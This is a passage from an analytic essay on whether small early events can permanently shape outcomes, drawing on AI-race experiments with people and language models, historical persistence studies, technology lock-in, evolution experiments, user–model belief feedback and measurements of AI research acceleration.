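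A later study, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that the choice of model matters more than the starting attitudes. Its agents share a stock of fish that regrows, and they can vote on rules and punish one another. Gupta and colleagues told the agents to begin with altruistic attitudes, selfish ones or a mixture, and ran each combination ten times with seven models. When fish regrew quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in how long groups lasted, and starting attitudes for 2 percent. When fish regrew slowly, the choice of model accounted for 6 percent, starting attitudes for 2 percent, and differences in how those attitudes affected each model for another 11 percent. Altruistic starts helped groups of several of the larger models, but groups of the smaller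 ones collapsed early regardless.

Gupta and colleagues' results show that a large change in initial attitudes can have a small average effect. They don't rule out the threshold that Vallinder and Hughes proposed, because the runs lasted at most 50 rounds and did not use the donor game.

### Races with people

The replicator models of safety races don't show how real people would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played companies in two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared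 the prize.

The winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The payoffs help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe end up with 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice and the other doesn't respond, the first wins outright. After allowing for the chance of losing everything, that player gets an average of 103 units when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent. A little unsafe behaviour is therefore tempting at every level of risk, unless the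 rival responds.

Players often responded to an opponent's unsafe choice by choosing unsafe themselves. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of that player choosing unsafe next by about 80 percent. Players tended to become more cautious when ahead and less cautious when behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. People who chose unsafe in the first round also chose it more often in later rounds.

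This last finding could mean that an aggressive opening sets off a lasting contest. But people who open aggressively may be more aggressive throughout, in which case a different first move would have changed little. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the software choose some players' first moves at random.

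### Races with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. They compared the results with an evolutionary model that includes four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that open with a safe or an unsafe move and then copy the opponent. The evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99.2 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98.0 percent when it is 60 percent, and 1.9 percent when it is 90 percent. The sharp drop between 60 and 90 percent is a tipping point in the level of risk. But the evolutionary model leaves out the plausible strategy of making one unsafe move to get ahead and then playing safe whatever the rival does.

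Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, didn't behave as the theory predicted. With the standard story about technology companies, it never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk. With other stories and the same rules, it chose that option up to about 33 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against the theory because, although the model recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of tests, it worked out how the race stood after another round in only 22 percent.

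Pham and colleagues also compared seven newer models with the human players over the first five rounds. People made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People varied much more than the models. A program sorted all the runs into eleven common patterns, and human players appeared in all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's runs fell into two.

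If companies delegated such decisions to AI, the choice of model might therefore matter more than luck in the opening rounds. The wording of the instructions could matter too. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

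### Why these results may not carry over

The experiments with people often deliberately placed groups near a boundary between outcomes. Salganik and colleagues used songs nobody knew, and Macy and colleagues pretested statements to find ones on which the parties had few existing opinions. This is a good way to find out whether small accidents can decide an outcome, but not how often the world is in such a position. Companies that develop AI already have customers, investors and rivals, which may push them all in the same direction regardless of who moves first.

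The stakes were also small. Participants had little reason to care what a face was called, and a player who lost a race in an online experiment lost only play money or a small payment. Real decisions about AI safety have much higher stakes, and people can argue, make binding agreements or appeal to a court. Strong incentives could make one outcome inevitable, but they could also give the winners a reason to defend a convention that began by accident.

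The most important limitation for the long run is that the experiments were short. The races lasted nine rounds on average, and the donor game ended after ten generations. The song worlds still differed at the end but were already converging, so a difference at the end of an experiment does not prove that there is a second attractor. Researchers could test for one by gradually replacing all the original members of each group and then checking whether the copies still differed.

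## Evidence from history and evolution

Assassination attempts sometimes come close to an experiment on history, although researchers can't rerun the twentieth century and compare the outcomes as they did with song charts. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. Luck of this kind has little to do with the state of a country beforehand. So if countries whose leaders died in such attacks later differ from those whose leaders survived, the death is probably the cause.

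### Assassination attempts

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) made this comparison for national leaders. The 2007 version of the paper lists 298 assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. To check whether survival was luck, Jones and Olken compared the leaders who died with those who survived on eight features of the leader and country in the year before the attempt, such as war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population differed clearly, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one such difference by chance about a third of the time.

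A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year if its autocrat died in an attack than if the autocrat survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years and much smaller after twenty, although changes of leader in the second decade were still 21 points more likely to follow the country's own rules. In democracies, the leader's death had no detectable effect on institutions.

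The results on war are weaker. A leader's death made no difference to whether a new war started. It seemed to make small conflicts more likely to escalate and large wars more likely to end, but both effects were of borderline statistical significance. Jones and Olken note that, taken literally, the first finding suggests the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. But an average effect is weak evidence about a single war, and the archduke isn't in their data because he was an heir, not a ruler.

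This is probably the best historical evidence that a tiny accident can change a country for a decade or more. It is much less useful to anyone trying to bring about a particular change. Three quarters of assassination attempts fail, and failed attempts seem to make democracy slightly less likely, so the expected effect of an attempt is small. Natural deaths of autocrats changed institutions much less than assassinations did, and only in extreme autocracies. The effect may be smaller because an ageing ruler has time to arrange the succession.

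### Leaders who died in office

National leaders' deaths from illness or accidents affected economic growth. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) compared growth in the five years before and the five years after 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death.

Single cases like this could be coincidences, so they tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. If leaders make no difference, the squared change in growth should average 2σ²/5, where σ is the normal year-to-year variation. If leaders do matter, and a new leader's quality is unrelated to the old one's, the average should be larger by 2θ², where θ is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. The squared changes were 31 percent larger than normal,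 and σ was about 6 percentage points, so θ is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would raise incomes by about 16 percent.

Jones and Olken found that the effect came from autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature, and found no effect in democracies. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, with no change on average. Good leaders are also hard to identify afterwards. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero.

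### Old events and present differences

Twenty years is short compared with the periods in the lock-in argument. A large group of economics studies, known as the persistence literature, covers centuries. In a well-known 2008 study, Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents on enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people slave traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size are poorer today.

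Antisemitism in German towns is another example. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many people blamed the Jews, and mobs in some towns murdered their Jewish neighbours while other towns spared them. Voigtländer and Voth found in *Persecution Perpetuated* that the towns with medieval pogroms were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. They used six measures, including votes for the Nazi party, deportations and letters to an antisemitic newspaper. In the pogrom of November 1938, attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94 percent of the towns that had had a pogrom in 1349 and 79 percent of those that hadn't.

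Neither study is about a small cause. The slave trades went on for centuries and took millions of people. Voigtländer and Voth use the pogroms as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so their result, if correct, means a local culture of antisemitism lasted nearly 600 years. It doesn't mean a town would have been more tolerant in 1938 if a single riot in 1349 had ended early.

Researchers also dispute whether such results are real. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, pointed out that neighbouring places resemble each other, which makes unrelated things look connected. Two random maps will often match if each varies smoothly, because a few large patches can easily line up. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value from two unrelated smooth maps. A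 standard test should find a significant link in about 5 percent of such cases, but it found one in 38 percent. For estimating an average, these 250 towns contained about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one main result from each of 30 persistence studies, allowing for broad regional trends and the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two results stayed significant at the 5 percent level. The table lists the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed.

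| Study | Original method | With Conley and Kelly's corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nunn on the slave trades | 0.3% | 24% |
| Voigtländer and Voth on antisemitism | 1.2% | 7% |

A lighter correction that also passed Conley and Kelly's checks gives 9 percent for Nunn's study. They stress that they haven't disproved any of the studies. An effect may well exist, but data this clustered can't establish its size.

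Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, criticise the German study for different reasons. On average, towns with a medieval pogrom gave the Nazis 1.4 percentage points more of the vote in 1928. A method less sensitive to extreme cases reduces this difference to 0.3 points. Fourteen of the 16 most extreme towns are in Bavaria, and Guinnane and Hoffman think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a better explanation. They accept that the link with the 1938 attacks is statistically robust, but say it rests on a misreading of the history.

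The *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* on Voth's website says the results barely change without Bavaria. That is true of four of the six measures, but the effect on the Nazi vote falls by half, to 0.7 points, and the effect on attacks in the 1920s falls by a quarter. The reply is right that differences of this size could be due to chance. Joseph Francis later recoded the historical sources with language models and called the findings fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) answer that a combined measure of antisemitism remains highly significant even with his codings, and that comparisons between nearby towns give almost the same results as before. Comparing neighbours is a good answer to the worry about regions. Writing about the literature as a whole in *Persistence*, Voth concedes that misattribution and selective testing are common but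 concludes that persistence is real.

Researchers choose these cases because something seems to have lasted, so the published studies could make persistence look too common even if every result were correct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 old events left a trace that survives today, and that researchers find all 20 but also mistakenly find a trace in 5 percent of the other 980. They would publish 69 links, 49 of them false. Nobody would write about the remaining 931 events, so readers could easily conclude that past events usually have lasting effects.

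### Keyboards and urns

Technology shows more clearly how an accident could last. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring type bars collided, and the layout of the 1870s was designed partly to prevent this. Typists then learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. According to David, this kept QWERTY in place long after jamming had stopped being a problem, even though a layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was faster. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

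The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the general argument in a 1989 model. Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. Buyers value their preferred technology 10 units more than the other, and each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth one unit more. Once either technology is more than 10 buyers ahead, every later buyer chooses it, even those who naturally prefer the other. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. From an even start, it takes an average of 121 buyers for one technology to win. A technology that starts three buyers ahead has a 64 percent chance of winning.

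A simple urn model shows why early events matter so much. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. An extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 67 percent, but one added when the urn holds 50 of each raises it only from 50 to 50.5 percent.

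This urn's long-run mix depends on how it started, but the urn has no attractors. If we instead draw three balls, returning each one before drawing the next, and add a ball of whichever colour came up more often, one colour eventually takes over almost completely. With y as red's share minus one half, the average change in that share is proportional to y/2 − 2y³, which is the cubic equation again.

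Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in 1990, arguing that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. A government study in 1956 had found no benefit from retraining typists. This is strong evidence that QWERTY does little harm, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. If several layouts were about equally good, chance would have had more influence on which one won.

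The historical accidents that last may often be the ones that matter least, because people have more reason to pay to replace a bad standard than a harmless one. Governments can also overturn a standard that no individual could change. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. An early choice about AI is therefore more likely to be permanent if the people it harms can't organise a switch, or if the people who benefit can prevent one.

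### Inventions that several people made

Accidents seem to affect which version of a technology wins much more than whether it appears at all. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and argued that inventions are largely inevitable once the necessary earlier knowledge exists.

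The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples have one hand on them, 264 have two or more, and 368 have none. So about 42 percent of the apples that anyone finds are "simultaneous discoveries", even though over a third of the apples remain on the tree. Many inventions could have been missed in the same way. Inventors in the same period also read the same journals, so they weren't fully independent.

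Societies that had no contact are a better test. People in the Americas developed farming, cities and writing independently of people in Eurasia, though in some cases thousands of years apart. Later generations can also make discoveries that earlier ones missed. Losing one inventor therefore probably just delays an invention, in most cases. Similarly, it is doubtful that stopping one AI company would prevent a technology for good, but a delay could still change who gets it first.

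### The abolition of slavery

Moral change might be less inevitable than invention, since machines work even when their users' moral views are wrong. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent and that slavery could plausibly have survived industrialisation. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and organised campaigns against it began with small groups, especially Quakers. MacAskill relies partly on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why many people in Britain disliked slavery for decades before anyone built a movement against it. In Brown's account, the American Revolution did much to turn that dislike into a campaign.

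Historians have long disagreed about why Britain turned against slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that it did so when its Caribbean colonies lost their economic importance. If so, the campaigners mostly sped up a change that was coming anyway. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, so abolition went against the country's economic interests. Others give more weight to resistance by enslaved people, especially the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791.

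Drescher's evidence makes a simple economic explanation hard to defend, but it doesn't establish MacAskill's stronger claim. Slavery might have been profitable in 1807 and still ended by 1950 for some other reason. The number of countries that abolished slavery doesn't establish his claim either, because the cases weren't independent. For example, Britain used its navy to press Brazil to stop importing slaves. Early abolition could also be reversed, as when Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 after France had abolished it in its colonies in 1794.

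An outcome can also be contingent without being sensitive to small causes. The British campaign involved hundreds of thousands of people over half a century. It could have failed, but that doesn't mean adding a pamphlet or cancelling a meeting would have changed the outcome.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Evolution is one of the few historical processes that scientists can replay. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we rewound the tape of life and let it run again, and thought the result would be very different. Richard Lenski had already begun an experiment that could test this on a small scale. In February 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day his team moves one percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria grow for about 6.6 generations. Every 500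 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population that it can later revive.

The twelve populations mostly evolved alike, and all of them grew faster and had larger cells. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to use the citrate in its flask, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. That population then grew several times larger than the others. None of the other eleven has evolved this ability after more than twice as many generations.

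Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested frozen samples to find out why. If the change needed only one very rare mutation, it should have been equally likely from any starting point. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from the population's first 15,000 generations. Cells from later samples did evolve the ability again, though rarely. So by about generation 20,000 some earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, though nobody watching at the time could have known that the mutation would matter.

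In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favored citrate use, and citrate users evolved many times, in some cases within 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria got glucose every day, so selection for citrate use was much weaker. The dependence on an early accident therefore came partly from the environment, since nearly every starting population evolved to use citrate when selection was stronger.

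In an earlier experiment from Lenski's laboratory, Michael Travisano and colleagues (1995) moved bacteria from all twelve populations to a different sugar, maltose. At first some populations grew much better on it than others. After 1,000 generations those differences had mostly disappeared, because selection acts on growth. Differences in cell size, which matters less for survival, largely remained.

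In their 2018 review of replay experiments and natural examples, Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos concluded that evolution often repeats itself when closely related populations face similar conditions, but less reliably when their histories differ more. For instance, lizards on several large Caribbean islands separately evolved similar types for living on twigs, trunks and grass, but nothing like the platypus has evolved outside Australia. Gould's question has no general answer, since the result depends on how different the starting points are, how strong selection is, and which trait we look at.

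### From past societies to AI

The historical studies that isolate a small cause well follow its effects for at most about twenty years. Studies that cover centuries can't isolate one, and even those periods are far shorter than the timescales in arguments about permanent lock-in.

The historical rates at which effects fade also come from societies in which every ruler died and every official could disobey, and AI might change both. Even if the effect of an assassination largely disappears within twenty years under ordinary politics, it could last longer under a ruler with loyal AI systems. AI could also make change faster, so the historical rates could be too high or too low.

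The finding about unconstrained leaders probably applies better to AI. Individual rulers mattered most where no party, legislature or voters could stop them. If AI systems took over the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order, the outcome would depend more on whoever gave the orders, and therefore on any accidents that put that person in charge. Rules that ensure several people or institutions can still refuse would reduce that dependence, even if nobody knew which leader was best.

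The maltose experiment fits the earlier point that competition between AI developers would erase differences in values only if those values affect success. We don't know whether they will. A company that trains cautious systems may lose or gain customers.

Lenski's freezer is the kind of stabilising technology that the lock-in argument describes, because it holds an almost unchanged copy of the original bacteria that researchers can revive at any time. But when they thaw the ancestor and grow it in a flask with its descendants from 50,000 generations later, the descendants grow about 70 percent faster and soon take over, so the copy lasts only because someone keeps it frozen and away from its competitors.

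## What the use of AI so far shows

Chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022, so it is too early to know whether any of their effects are permanent. But researchers can already check for the feedbacks that could make an early difference last, and roughly estimate how strong they are.

### Beliefs that pass between users and models

Language models learn from what people write and which answers people prefer, and people then learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a whole population stuck with a false belief. They use "lock-in" to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, a narrower sense than Finnveden and colleagues use.

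In their model, an AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a noisy measurement. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result, and each user treats that report as independent evidence. But the report already contains the user's own earlier belief, so the user counts it twice. The AI then learns from the result, and the cycle repeats. The outcome depends on

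(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user's stated belief and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means full trust. If the product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is larger, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough.

Above the threshold, echoes of old measurements grow exponentially, while new measurements add to confidence only at a steady rate. If the product is 1.1, the equations imply that each round counts about 5 percent less than the one before. The first 15 rounds then account for half of the final belief, so early accidents have a permanent effect. The group can settle on any value, so the model resembles the urn, which can settle at any mix of colours, more than the cubic equation, which has two possible outcomes.

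However, a belief is "wrong" here if it is off by any amount. With 100 users and a product of 1.1, the final belief typically misses the truth by about 2 percent of the usual error in a single measurement, because it averages many people's measurements over dozens of rounds. The error would be serious if the early evidence misled most people in the same way. The model also leaves out fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people, and Qiu and colleagues expect both to work against lock-in.

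They also simulated the loop in words, using a hundred agents all played by the language model GPT-4.1 nano. The agents held opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had taken its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work among copies of one model that are told to trust the authority and receive no new evidence. The copies also share the model's biases, which may have influenced which extreme they reached.

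The evidence on real users comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the data and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts in the same cluster. They measured diversity as

D = 1 − log E[T/Tᵤᵥ] / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the tree, Tᵤᵥ is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, and E is the average over such pairs. D is 1 if all the concepts people mention are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

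The website switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on three dates that could be studied, and the trend in the diversity of concepts about morality, politics or religion turned downwards at each one. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5.

A change in who used the service could explain these results. To check this, Qiu and colleagues looked at the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for differences between individuals. All six of their measures then suggested that diversity fell after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

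The measure is also very sensitive to repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, if one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice and all other pairs are unrelated, D is only 0.5. A few people repeatedly sending similar messages could therefore lower D a lot. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, but less obvious repetition could remain.

Even a real drop in diversity wouldn't show that the loop caused it. A new version may answer differently, and so prompt different follow-up questions, even if it wasn't trained on users' conversations. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops happen, and propose randomised experiments. For example, a company could give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical model that wasn't. If the loop is responsible, diversity should fall more in the first group.

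### Whether leads last

A lead at a fixed level of capability seems to disappear quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs 100 times what a smaller rival can afford today would be within its budget in less than two years. But the rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition and 24-fold on another mathematics test.

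Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a more direct measure of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day with the history of the best closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The table also includes two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

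| Ability | Period or date | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, AISI | Model released in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The four-month figure is probably too low. Under that measure, an open model has caught up once it is no longer significantly worse. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that the leading companies don't always release their best models.

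The leading models also keep improving while others catch up. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model had reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). So a company can lose each particular advantage within months and still stay ahead, as long as it keeps improving. Its lead in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, as in the simple growth equation.

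By Globaia's count from Epoch AI's data, the top score has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023. This is some evidence against the idea that a lead in AI reinforces itself. But laboratories release models at different times, so a change of leader may only show which laboratory released a model most recently. Computing power may also spread more slowly than capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, though one site is weak evidence of China's total capacity.

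To find out whether leads last, researchers would need to track what a leader gains during its months ahead. The lead is temporary if the extra customers, chips and research speed disappear once rivals match the leader's model, but it is compounding if the leader keeps them and reaches the next level further ahead. Researchers would also need to check whether the lag between leader and rivals changes with how easily rivals can learn from the leader, since it could lengthen if companies published less or kept their best models private.

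### How strong the research feedback is

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous. A task counts towards the 26 percent only if it reaches the level "AI leads", so a modest improvement could bring many tasks up to that level at once. Claude may also overrate its own role.

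OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Neither figure shows the growth exponent, which describes how an improvement in AI changes the speed of further improvement, or even how much time researchers save. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. With a success rate of 23 percent, trying the agent first and redoing its failures takes 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At 46 percent, it takes 2.6 hours. If checking takes only 15 minutes, the averages are 2.6 and 1.9 hours. The share of work that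 AI does is also hard to interpret because, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out, having AI changes which work a company does.

Saving researchers' time doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about 5 times faster to double the pace of AI progress, and puts the figure implied by another group's model at around 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the effect it had observed, or about 40 times if that effect was fourfold. The main disagreement is over how far limited computing power and other bottlenecks hold research back. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

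METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on the starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites earlier figures from Anthropic, in which moving the start of the acceleration from one model to the next raised it from 1.86 to 4.28 times.

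Progress could also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies began building models that reason at length before answering.

Suppose, however, that all of the recent acceleration came from the feedback. In the simple growth equation, if growth becomes m times as fast over one year, then

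r = 1 + (1 − 1/m)/g

where g is the earlier growth rate per year. A doubling gives an r of about 1.46 if AI's research ability was previously growing 3-fold a year, and 1.22 if it was growing 10-fold. With an acceleration of only 1.1 times, the 3-fold case gives 1.08. Nobody knows which value of g is right, because points on a capability index have no known relation to research ability.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Ord's point about measurements over a limited range applies to that extrapolation too.

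Restricting experiments with one class of AI model can shift work to other models without greatly reducing the total computing power used, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. In the week after OpenAI introduced new security rules for its Astra model, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent. According to OpenAI, work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. This was one week at one company, so it doesn't show what a longer or wider restriction would do.

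### Warning signs of a tipping point

The measures so far don't show how close a system is to a boundary. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Disturbances then pile up, so the system's state also varies more. Both signs appear in the cubic equation as the first firm's standing advantage h rises towards the critical value of 0.385:

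| h | Position of the lower attractor | Time to halve a small disturbance | Variance, compared with h = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

The warning signs appear because the pull back towards the attractor weakens, so they can fail if one large shock carries the system across the boundary while the pull is still strong. They also fail if h rises too fast for anyone to measure several recoveries. And they give no useful warning when a system has never settled, which may be the most important case for AI. Two firms that start nearly level in the cubic are an example.

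False alarms are possible too. Variance rises when the shocks get bigger, and recovery can slow down in a system with only one attractor. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that could tip purely by chance. When they looked back at the ones that had tipped, they often found apparent warnings, so studying only past collapses makes the signs look more reliable than they are.

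The studies of AI use described above didn't test these signs. Qiu and colleagues call falling diversity an early indicator of lock-in, but a fall in the variety of people's ideas is different from slower recovery and almost the opposite of rising variance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's "early warning threshold" for automated research. That threshold is a level of AI capability or research speed that Anthropic chose in advance, so crossing it doesn't show that society is near a tipping point.

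Researchers could test for slower recovery by measuring how long people take to regain a skill after relying on AI, or how long rivals take to catch up after each major release. If leads kept taking longer to close, they might soon become self-reinforcing. The lag of open models rose from three months to four on Epoch AI's general measure, but AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Each comparison has only two averages, too few to establish a trend. A proper test would need the catch-up time after each of many releases, and would have to account for changes in what companies publish and how much rivals spend.

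## Judgements about which early actions matter most

Without a measure of how close the world is to a boundary, people who recommend a particular early action rely mostly on judgement. Some judgements are easy to check later, such as whether AI will automate coding by 2028. But if governments sign a treaty on AI and the next century goes well, nobody will be able to observe how the century would have gone without the treaty. Expert opinion and written scenarios can show what a proposal assumes and whether its steps fit together, but not how much the proposal would change the long-run outcome.

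In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Extinction is a clear case of lock-in, but these answers don't show whether the researchers thought a small action now could change the odds. MacAskill forecasts lock-in directly, estimating that the variance in the future's value will fall by a third this century, but this is one person's estimate and doesn't cover which actions would affect the result.

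### Changing the state, the rules or the date

MacAskill collects many possible actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. They differ in what they would change:

| What changes | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| The current state | Giving AI good values; putting responsible people in charge; keeping democracies ahead |
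| The rules | Legal rights for AI systems; governance of the project that builds superintelligence; division of resources in space |
| The date of commitment | Preventing autocracy; making agreements temporary; slowing an intelligence explosion |

(Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best people at every intellectual task.)

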